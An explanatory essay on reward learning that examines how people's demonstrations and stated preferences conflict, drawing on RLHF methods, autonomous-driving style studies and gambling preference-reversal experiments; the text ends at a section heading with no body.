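# When what people demonstrate conflicts with what they say they prefer

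## Two signals from one person, and how each is turned into a reward

Reward learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, instead of having a programmer write the goal by hand. Most of this evidence consists of demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is behaviour that a person produces, on purpose or in the course of ordinary life, such as guiding a robot arm through a task, playing a game or writing an answer to a question. A comparison is a person's judgement that one of two behaviours or texts is better than the other. Engineers often collect both, and a fused learner uses both to train a single reward or a single policy (the rule by which a machine picks its actions). But the two can disagree, because people judge some things to be better and then do something else, and the disagreement often stays in the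 same direction however much data the learner gathers.

From this evidence the learner infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour and stands in for what the person wants. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, collects scores and shifts towards whatever scores well. This works well when the score is easy to state, as in a video game that counts points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is hard to state. A designer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a simple formula will often score highly but leave the table in a state nobody wanted. The researchers instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was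 better. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of one person's feedback was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games in the study.

The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, dates from around 2000. It starts from a person's demonstrations and searches for a reward that would explain them.

### One formula with two menus

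Neither signal is a reward yet. To get from one to the other the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce their behaviour and judgements. Early work assumed that demonstrators behave optimally. As Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount, the field soon moved to a more forgiving assumption, the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, under which people choose better behaviour more often than worse without always choosing the best. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. For a demonstration, the model treats the person as having picked one behaviour out of everything they could have done:

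P(person demonstrates A) = exp(β × r(A)) / Σ exp(β × r(X)), where the sum runs over every possible behaviour X

Here r(A) is the total reward of behaviour A, and the rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0, and the chance of an error approaches zero as β goes to infinity.

A comparison uses the same rule with only two options on the menu:

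P(person prefers A to B) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If A is worth one unit of reward more than B, the person picks A half the time when β = 0, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 95% when β = 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

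The learner starts with many candidate reward functions, uses the formulas to compute how probable each one makes the observed choice, and moves its belief towards the candidates that make that choice most probable. The demonstration formula is harder to use in practice because the sum in its denominator runs over a very large and possibly infinite set, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out. Practical methods sample from the set or restrict it. Where chance affects what happens next, nobody can choose a whole course of behaviour in advance, so Ghosal and colleagues apply the exponential rule to each action in turn.

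The two formulas differ only in the set of options, which is the central observation of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). Jeon and colleagues call human behaviour a reward-rational choice if it can be modelled as an approximately reward-maximising pick from some set of options. The options may be explicit (two clips on a screen) or implicit (all the other ways one could have moved the arm). A person who switches a robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", and shoes lined up by the front door are also evidence of a preference, since somebody made the effort to line them up. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that assumes least, for a person whose choices are on average within a fixed distance of the best. β falls as that distance grows.

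They acknowledged that nobody observes the implicit set of options a person chooses from, so the learner may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward.

If the observations are independent of each other given the reward r, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. Each factor may have its own menu and its own β, but all share the same r. This method therefore depends on the assumption that one reward underlies everything the person does and says.

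The assumption is still in use. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops by inferring what they call a shared latent reward function, under the same independence condition. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), who combined demonstrations and comparisons earlier in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, assumed one human with one intention who communicates it through two channels. But their training protocol has an expert who demonstrates and an annotator who compares, "possibly the same as the expert", so the single reward may have to cover two people.

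### Error, ambiguity and conflict

Two signals can fail to line up for quite different reasons, and only one of them is a real threat to the single-reward assumption.

People sometimes press the wrong key or look away from the clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random on 10% of comparisons, because such slips happen even when one clip is obviously better. Random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed, since they have no consistent direction and average out over many comparisons. For example, a person who picks the better of two options 73% of the time has less than a one in a hundred thousand chance of picking the worse one at least half the time over a hundred independent tries.

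More data doesn't remove ambiguity, but ambiguity is harmless in the sense that the evidence doesn't contradict itself. The evidence just fits more than one reward. Adding ten points to the score of every behaviour leaves the probabilities in both formulas above unchanged, so no number of choices could reveal the extra points. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out formally which differences between reward functions can't be detected from demonstrations or comparisons, even with infinite data.

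The two signals leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both paths end at the goal, the answer rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but leaves the value of the goal open. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more rewards, because the person could also have wandered off and never reached the goal. One demonstration can therefore narrow down the reward further than one comparison, but a complete set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity than a complete set of demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for optimal demonstrations and error-free comparisons. The reason is that comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including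 ones with different starting points, whereas a demonstration bears only on the alternatives available from its own start. The main argument for combining the signals is that each can fill in what the other leaves open.

Systematic conflict is different because no single reward function can reproduce both signals. For example, a person might leave the pans in the sink nine evenings out of ten, but prefer the washed pans nine times out of ten when shown videos of both outcomes. Leaving the pans must have the higher reward to explain her behaviour, but the lower reward to explain her judgements. Giving the two signals different values of β doesn't help, because a positive β scales the difference between two rewards without changing its sign.

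A fused learner still returns an answer when the two signals conflict. With one β for both signals, and 100 evenings and 100 comparisons to learn from, the best-fitting reward implies that she is indifferent to dirty pans, which matches neither what she does nor what she says. With 100 evenings and 900 comparisons, it implies that she favours washed pans by 82 to 18. With 900 evenings and 100 comparisons, it implies that she favours dirty pans by the same margin. The inferred reward depends on how much of each signal the engineers happened to collect, and more data in the same proportions will only make the learner more certain of it.

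The noisy-rational model cannot represent this well. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw, 2022), it breaks down when people's departures from optimal behaviour are consistent over time instead of independent of one another. Ghosal and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or undue optimism about outcomes. The resulting behaviour did not fit the Boltzmann model at any β above zero, though fitting β to data still helped with some of the biases. A human model is misspecified when it is wrong in a way that more data does not correct. Jeon and colleagues warned that with such a model the robot might infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand. The learner cannot simply infer the right human model from behaviour either, because, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes, a 2018 proof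 showed that one generally cannot infer a person's reward and their way of acting on it at the same time.

### Four causes of conflict

Four common causes make a person's conduct reliably differ from their judgement, and they do not all affect the same signal.

The simplest cause of conflict is a skill limit, where the person cannot produce the behaviour they would judge best. An amateur violinist can hear that a professional's recording is better than her own playing, but she cannot play like that. Skill limits make her demonstration worse than the performance she would prefer. The demonstration formula assumes she could have chosen any possible performance, including the professional's, so a learner that takes the formula at face value infers that she likes scratchy notes. Christiano and colleagues gave this as a reason to use comparisons, since people can recognise some behaviour that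 they cannot demonstrate, such as the right movements for a robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human one. Ibarz and colleagues add that a demonstrator needs to know how to do the task, while a judge only needs to be able to tell good outcomes from bad.

When effort is the cause, the person could do better but doesn't find it worth the time or trouble. This is the most likely explanation for the pans. It also distorts the demonstration towards whatever is quick and easy, because the person acts on the value of the result minus the effort of getting it, and the learner mistakes that difference for the value of the result alone. A comparison takes the same few seconds whichever video the person chooses, so the effort of washing up barely affects it.

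Demonstrating can be tiring even when somebody has asked for it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), one group of twelve people taught a robot by answering comparison questions, and a separate group of twelve taught it by physically moving it through corrected motions. Mean physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Demonstrators therefore have a motive to cut corners, though these figures do not show that anyone did.

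Effort is an awkward case because a person who avoids it may not be making a mistake. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes resource-rational analysis, a line of psychology that treats many apparent lapses as sensible decisions by people with limited resources. Leaving the pans may be right for a tired person at eleven at night. That choice becomes misleading when a learner passes it on as a preference to a dishwashing robot, which never gets tired.

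Aspirational judgement affects the comparison instead. The person judges by how they wish to be or act rather than how they do act. For example, someone shown two weekly menus picks the one with lentils and vegetables, then orders pizza twice that week. The comparison overstates what the person admires, relative to their conduct. Calling this a distortion takes a side, since one could equally hold that the menu choice reflects what the person wants and the pizza is the lapse.

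Framing is the hardest of the four to generalize about. A change of role, wording or response format changes the preference a person expresses. Suppose a manager has two applicants, one solid all round and one with striking strengths and equally striking faults. The manager may name the second applicant both when asked whom to hire, because the strengths come to mind, and when asked whom to turn down, because the faults do. Framing can bias either signal, and the direction depends on the frame. The bias stays the same as long as the frame does, so it does not average out. Demonstrating and comparing are themselves different frames, since one asks a person to act and the other to judge, and that difference alone might cause some conflict.

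All four causes concern a single person, so it matters who gave each signal. When one person demonstrates and another compares, the signals can conflict without any of these causes, because the two people may want different things or hold different standards. The same is true of simulated judges, whose preferences are whatever the experimenter programmed.

### How language-model training uses both signals

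Large language models get both signals in sequence. A new model has learned only to continue text, and may follow one question with another. The standard recipe for turning it into an assistant comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, and the team trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors also ranked alternative outputs from the models on 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model to score well with the reward model, on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the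 terms used above, the example answers are demonstrations and the rankings are comparisons. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning infers no reward from the demonstrations and instead trains the model to copy them, including their weaknesses. Although one pool of contractors supplied both signals, the rankings that trained the reward model covered only outputs from models, so we can't tell from them whether a contractor would have preferred a model's answer to one of their own.

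Training recipes have since grown more complicated. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024. Its fine-tuning stage uses about a million examples, most of them generated by other models, and it ends with a further round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Several recent recipes train a set of specialist models, nine or more in some cases, and then distil them into one. In models of this kind, a large share of the demonstrations no longer comes from human writers.

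## Drivers who prefer a more cautious car than they drive

In language-model training, the contractor who writes an answer rarely gets to rank it against others. Driving allows a cleaner test of whether people prefer what they demonstrate, because a simulator can record someone's driving and later replay it with the same person as a passenger. Whether people want a car that drives as they do also matters to car makers. Several research groups have used inverse reinforcement learning to copy a driver's style from recordings, assuming that aggressive drivers want aggressive self-driving cars and careful drivers want careful ones.

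Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested that assumption with fifteen students, twelve of them aged 18 to 24. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually do. The students returned on a later date to ride as passengers through four situations from the route: a lane change behind a slowing car, a harder lane change with another car coming up fast in the next lane, a left turn after a stop light, and a right turn on green.

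The students rode through each situation in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive one that the researchers had prepared as reference points. They then rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving and how much they would like it for everyday use. The style with the highest everyday-use rating counted as the preferred one. Different ratings for two styles imply a comparison, though a rating is not strictly a comparison itself. The study is valuable here because the driving and the ratings came from the same person.

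### The disguise and the score

The design only works if people do not recognise their own drive, and in pilot runs some of them did. One remembered stopping at a junction because they had braked too early. Basu and colleagues therefore adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, shuffled the order of the situations, and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble on the expressway without changing the distances between cars. They also avoided the phrase "driving style" in front of participants.

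The researchers computed a defensiveness score to place a student's own style and preferred style on one scale. On the expressway, the score combined measures such as the average distance to the car in front and the time headway, which is that distance divided by the following car's speed. At junctions, it used braking distance, time to stop, and the speed of the approach and the turn. The researchers reversed the sign of the speed measures so that a higher number always meant more caution, put each measure on a common scale across participants, and took the plain average for each person in each situation. Thirteen of the fifteen students scored between the aggressive and the defensive car overall.

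The preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = .0121). If there were no real difference, about one such study in eighty would find a difference this large. Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own in at least one situation.

The students mostly thought they were choosing their own driving style. In each situation, between 80 and 93% preferred the style they had rated as closest to their own. Across situations, the defensiveness of the preferred style correlated .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the style they thought was theirs correlated only .40 with their real one, and between 46 and 67% of them, depending on the situation, picked the wrong drive as their own. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

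### How much weight the result can bear

The p-value is probably too small, because the test treats each student's answer for each situation as a separate observation, about sixty in all, and four answers from the same student are hardly independent. When the situations were tested separately, only the harder lane change and the left turn showed a significant difference.

In the ordinary lane change, by contrast, students on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own. Several had driven more cautiously than the defensive car but still preferred it. One student, riding in a copy of their own drive, remarked that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have". Basu and colleagues take the difference between situations as evidence that preferences depend on context. That may be right, but the limited choice of styles could also explain the difference. With only four on offer,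 the most cautious driver can only choose something bolder, and the boldest can only choose something more cautious. In the harder lane change and the left turn, the defensive car was far more cautious than nearly all the students, so everyone who picked it moved the average a long way toward caution. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how cautious the researchers made the defensive car. They acknowledge that they learned which of a few options people liked best, not the style people actually wanted.

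The simulator also had no moving platform, so nobody felt the braking or the turns. Later studies have dealt with that problem and some of the others.

### Motion simulators and a real motorway

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a full car cabin on a moving platform. Forty-two people started and 32 finished; ten dropped out with motion sickness. Participants first steered along a winding rural road while the computer controlled the speed. The researchers told them this was to get to know the route, but secretly recorded their steering. Participants then rode in a replay of their own steering and in three computer-driven styles. The "passive" style took curves gently and moved over for oncoming trucks, the "sportive" style cut corners, and the third kept to the centre of the lane.

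People rated the passive style above replays of their own steering on comfort (8.40 against 7.06 out of ten) and trust (3.95 against 3.55 out of five), and rated the sportive style lowest. The student study found the same pattern, but this one had twice as many people and real motion. The lane-centred car also beat the replays on perceived reliability, which a preference for caution does not easily explain. Replays include any wobble from steering an unfamiliar simulator, which the computer does not produce, so part of the gap may come from people's limited skill.

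Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let people adjust the driving style themselves instead of choosing from a few fixed ones. Fourteen people drove a simulated highway and then adjusted an automated car on a touchscreen until they found its behaviour comfortable and acceptable. The automated drives were slower and smoother than the manual ones, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. This study comes about as close as any of these to asking people for their ideal car. The results are hard to interpret, because the paper gives no significance tests and the controller itself may account for some of the differences. For example, people could not adjust lane position.

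Not all drivers want a car that is more cautious than they are. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate individual drivers, then made the imitation more or less aggressive. Of 24 people who tried the different versions in a motion simulator, more than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the plain copy, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version as more competent and trustworthy than the copy, which does not fit well with a general preference for caution. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they ran many correlations on 24 people.

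The most puzzling result comes from the only one of these studies done on a public road. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive along a motorway near Stuttgart. On the way out they drove as usual, unaware of the measuring equipment in the boot. On the way back they demonstrated the style they would want from an automated car. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), they averaged 0.38 on the way out and 0.36 on the way back, a difference well within chance. They then rode the same route in a car with a safety driver and driver-assistance systems, which the researchers presented as more automated than it was. This car averaged 0.18. Asked afterwards which style they would choose, with more than one answer allowed, 26 of the 42 named the more cautious car's.

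So most of these people accepted, as passengers, a driving style that they had not demonstrated when asked to show what they wanted. Drivers whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who normally drove more aggressively than the car rated it 1.83. A car can evidently be too cautious for a fast driver. Employees of a car maker may also rate its cars more favorably than the public would.

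### Mistaken self-image

Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. If they are right, people are mistaken about how they drive, and there is good evidence that they know their own driving poorly. Only 18% of the people in the rural-road simulator clearly recognised the replay of their own steering, and 23% saw no resemblance. The students identified their own drive between 33 and 54% of the time, when guessing among four drives would have been right about 25% of the time.

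The .86 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the students rated liking and similarity in the same interview, about the same ride. A student who thinks well of her own driving and enjoys a ride may conclude that it was her own, in which case she rates the ride as similar because she liked it. The study's design cannot distinguish this explanation from the conclusion that Basu and colleagues drew.

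A survey is a better check because it asks people directly how they see their own driving. Craig and Nojoumian, in *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, asked 352 people how they drive, then asked the same questions about how a self-driving car should drive. They recruited through social media, a polling site and university e-mail. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. Driving more than five miles an hour over the limit on a highway, for example, scored 1. Respondents averaged 0.482 for themselves and 0.381 for the car. Men wanted a slightly more aggressive car than women did, but both groups wanted the car to drive more cautiously than they said they did.

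Both averages are self-reported, so the survey can't show how people actually drive. But it does suggest that mistaken self-image isn't the whole explanation. If people just wanted the car to drive the way they think they do, the two averages should have been about equal. Some of the gap may come from the law, since a person can admit on a form to speeding and still hesitate to ask a manufacturer for a car that speeds.

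Suppose a woman follows one second behind the car in front but believes she leaves two. A car trained on her demonstrations alone will leave one second. She will think it is tailgating, and she may insist that she never drives like that. The car has copied her accurately, but she wanted it to drive the way she believes she does. Showing her a recording of her driving might settle the matter, though nobody can predict whether she would change her mind about the car or about her driving.

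### Aspiration

She might instead know that she follows too closely and wish she didn't. Her preference for the cautious car would then be aspirational. This explanation fits the survey, in which respondents admitted to one driving style and asked for another. It also fits Schrum and colleagues' finding that more conscientious participants tended to rate the cautious version above the copy of their own driving for competence and trust.

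Two findings give reason to doubt that drivers who say they prefer a more cautious car are only describing an aspiration. Haselberger and colleagues asked people at fixed points during each ride how relaxed they felt, and the ranking matched the one from the questionnaires afterwards, with the passive style first and people's own steering third. Someone who reports feeling tense in a bend is probably not describing an ideal. The motorway study is even harder to reconcile with aspiration, because its drivers were explicitly invited to show better driving and drove as before. A more careful demonstration would have taken no extra skill and little effort, since anyone who can follow at a one-second gap can follow at a two-second gap.

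None of these studies asked people which style they ought to use when they themselves are driving. That would be the obvious test, because it would keep them in the role of driver and change only whether they are acting or judging.

If drivers prefer a more cautious car because they wish they drove more cautiously, a car trained on their demonstrations would make permanent a habit they would like to break. Whether that is an error depends on whether the car should follow their habits or their ideals, which cannot be determined from recordings of their driving.

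### From driver to passenger

In every experiment described above, people went from acting to judging and also from the driver's seat to the passenger's. The change of seat alone could explain the whole result. A driver knows when she is about to brake and can correct a misjudgement, whereas a passenger has to wait and see. If the same gap to the car in front is worth more to her as a passenger than as a driver, then her demonstration and her judgement are both correct, and they don't conflict because they concern two situations with different rewards.

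Before anyone tested this on self-driving cars, psychologists had evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Basu and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Horswill and McKenna for this finding. The motorway drivers seemed aware of this difference in themselves. On a scale from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty), they rated their own driving at 2.62 but guessed that a passenger would rate it at 2.90. In the simulator study *Personalizing automated driving speed to enhance user experience and performance*, 52 people rode at their own recorded speed and at 20 km/h above it. They found their own speed more comfortable, and perceived safety accounted for the entire effect. Nobody rode at a lower speed, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked a slower car even more.

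The evidence on trust supports the same conclusion. Among survey respondents who said they trusted or somewhat trusted the technology, Craig and Nojoumian found no significant gap between how people said they drove and how they wanted the car to drive. A passenger who trusts the car has less need for a safety margin. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that such people want a car that drives as they do, but the result doesn't fully support this, because a real gap can fail to reach significance in a smaller group.

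The fast drivers who liked the aggressive version in the study by Schrum and colleagues do not refute the role account, because a passenger's reward need not be more cautious than a driver's. But an account that fits a shift in either direction predicts rather little, and it needs its own test, such as one that lets some passengers take over the wheel while the car's behaviour stays the same. Even so, the change of role has the best support of the three explanations. It accounts for the tension people reported mid-ride. It also explains why the motorway drivers could not or did not demonstrate what they later accepted, since they were still driving, whatever the experimenter asked them to imagine. People's mistaken ideas of how they drive probably add to the effect.

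On this account, a car trained only on demonstrations would learn correctly how she drives but wrongly apply it when she is a passenger. The same recordings might work well for a system that assists her while she drives. The error arises because the reward function includes speed and distance but not who is in control. More recordings of her driving will not correct it, because she is in control in all of them. A fused learner that added her judgements as a passenger without recording the change of role could settle on a following distance that suits her in neither role.

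## Gamblers who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

Many people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. In the driving studies, people changed seats as well as tasks, so it is hard to tell which change caused the conflict. In the gambling experiments, the same person judges the same bets in the same role, often within an hour or two, and only the form of the question changes. Skill and effort are not obvious causes either, since pricing a bet takes no special talent and little more effort than choosing one.

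People compare two bets directly when they choose between them, and rank them implicitly when they price each one separately. Both are judgements rather than demonstrations, so the experiments bear on reward learning indirectly. If a person's ranking changes between two ways of judging, there is less reason to expect it to stay the same between judging and acting.

### The bets

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly equal expected value (the average result over many plays). One bet in each pair offered a likely small win and the other an unlikely large one. In one pair, the likely bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

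In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the likely bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then asked more for the likely bet, and 144 never did.

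Indifference does not explain these reversals. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose on a scale from 1 to 4. When they chose the likely bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later put a higher price on the other bet and 3.06 if they did not.

Carelessness does not explain the reversals either, because they are systematic. Lichtenstein and Slovic assumed that a fraction p of the answers came from a true preference for the likely bet, that p was the same in both tasks, and that people sometimes reported the opposite by mistake, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed mix of answers then fixes the value of p × (1 − p), whatever the two error rates are. In the first experiment it was .295, which is impossible because p × (1 − p) is at most .25, when p is one half. And if p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common,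 but 42.5% of the answers reversed in the predicted direction and only 3.1% in the other.

### Real money

None of those students gambled. In a later experiment in the same paper, 14 others played their bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. Each made every choice and named every price three times. Before the third answer, which was binding, the experimenter reminded them of their first two and urged them to reconsider.

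The pricing rule gave students a reason to state the lowest price they would really accept. After a student named a selling price, the wheel generated a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the student sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played it. A student who overstated the price would sometimes have to play a bet they would rather have sold, and one who understated it would sometimes sell for less than the bet was worth to them.

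Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, and 44 people completed it with their own money, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. A full game took one to four hours. Nobody played with chips worth more than 25 cents, but one player lost $82.75.

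The table shows how often people reversed in each experiment, as a share of the times they had chosen the bet in question.

| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the likely bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |
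| 44 casino players | Selling | Real, their own | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included bad bets, on which players could expect to lose. These helped to rule out the explanation that gamblers overprice long shots because a high selling price makes it more likely that they get to play. With bad bets, that motive would work against the effect, but players still reversed. When they chose the bet with the larger possible loss over the safer one, they later priced the safer one higher 76% of the time. This figure is less reliable than the result for good bets because it leaves out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly because the player had given one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

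Economists had reason to hope that the effect was an artefact, since standard theory derives both choices and prices from the same preferences. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) tried to explain it away, partly by giving people a financial reason to answer carefully. The effect persisted despite their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). Grether and Plott observed more reversals with incentives than without, though a later analysis casts doubt on the measure they used for this comparison.

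### Why prices and choices come apart

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else. The adjustment is rough and usually too small. A likely bet needs hardly any adjustment, so its price comes out about right, but a long shot needs a lot, so its price comes out too high. The selling prices fit this account well. In the first experiment, students on average priced the likely bets 7 cents below expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it.

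The experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets, gives more direct evidence. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the likely bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of .55), but the relative size of the prize was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices. People evidently focused on different features of the bets when pricing them than when choosing between them.

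This idea is a case of scale compatibility, the principle that a feature counts for more when the answer is on the same scale as the feature. Prices are in dollars, so people setting a price give more weight to the dollar amounts and less to the probabilities. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that the same bias might lead a used-car buyer making a counteroffer to rely too much on the seller's asking price and too little on the car's condition.

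A rival explanation was that people's choices are themselves inconsistent. Suppose a man prefers the likely bet to the long shot but prices them at $4 and $6, and is then offered a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If he takes the cash over the long shot, he overpriced the long shot. But if he prefers the long shot to the cash, and the cash to the likely bet, his choices are circular and mispricing is not the cause. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that circular choices could not adequately explain the effect and that its main cause was the overpricing of long shots. The effect violates what they call procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. They found a similar reversal in preferences about time and explained it in the same way.

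Choices are biased too. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing value to make two options equally attractive. The more important attribute weighs more in choice than in matching, which the paper called the prominence effect. For example, a parent might choose a $300 child seat over a $120 one because it is safer. Asked what price would make the safer seat only as attractive as the cheaper one, the same parent might say $200, which implies that at $300 it is less attractive than the cheaper one. Choosing encourages people to decide on safety alone, without the trade-off against money that matching requires.

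*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other kinds of question. Judgements of how strongly people prefer an option resemble choices, money values resemble matching, and ratings fall in between. This matters for reward learning because engineers often use ratings as a convenient substitute for comparisons, as the first driving study in effect did.

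### Side by side or alone

In the gambling experiments, people saw two bets together when they chose but only one when they named a price, so the tasks differed in more than the type of response. One student said his assessment of the long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated that difference by asking for a price every time. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more. Hsee argues that most people cannot tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover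 is a defect. An attribute that is hard to judge in isolation therefore has more influence when options appear side by side.

Hsee found the same with job candidates. Students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and the other with far more experience of a programming language. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the averages. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. Judging options separately can even lead people to value less over more. In a study by Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference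 reversed when people saw the two sets together.

When Hsee had people judge the dictionaries and the programmers separately, a different group judged each option. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but unlike the gambling experiments, these studies do not show any individual reversing a preference.

It is not settled how much of the gambling result depends on whether people see the bets together or apart. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that people favoured the riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them jointly, whether they were choosing or pricing. This suggests that the type of response hardly matters. But earlier work by Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the probabilities, even though people rate each bet by itself. The type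 of response and whether the bets are seen together probably both contribute.

For reward learning, the difference between joint and separate evaluation may matter more than the one between prices and choices, because it resembles the difference between comparisons and demonstrations. Someone comparing two video clips sees both, whereas a demonstrator produces one behaviour without seeing an alternative. This makes her more like Hsee's shopper, who sees only one dictionary, than like the noisy-rational chooser, who considers every available option. A driver can easily feel that her braking is rough, but she may not know whether a 1.4-second gap to the car ahead is short until she sees a two-second one. Her demonstration would then be weak evidence of how much she values following distance, even if distance decides her comparisons.

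This is an extrapolation, since no one in these experiments was asked to demonstrate a task. Hsee and colleagues also describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people remember earlier options, and an experienced driver has many earlier drives to remember.

### Whether practice removes the reversal

Some economists reply that preference reversal is a beginner's error that disappears once people have some experience of trading and have seen the consequences. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested incentives, repetition and feedback in matched market and non-market settings. Collins and James credit these factors with making reversals less common. In another experiment, people named selling prices in repeated sealed-bid auctions. Their prices initially contradicted their choices in the usual way, but by the end the reversals were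 worth significantly less money. Some studies with repetition and feedback have found reversals in both directions at similar rates, which looks more like random error than bias.

So the effect is not a fixed feature of how people value things. It is less clear whether markets uncover a preference people already had, because an auction also shows them what others will accept, and they may just learn to name a normal price. Judging by the casino players, gambling experience does not seem to be enough. People who supply data for reward learning are rarely in an auction trader's position, since an annotator who prefers the wrong clip loses nothing and usually never finds out.

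### Constructed preferences

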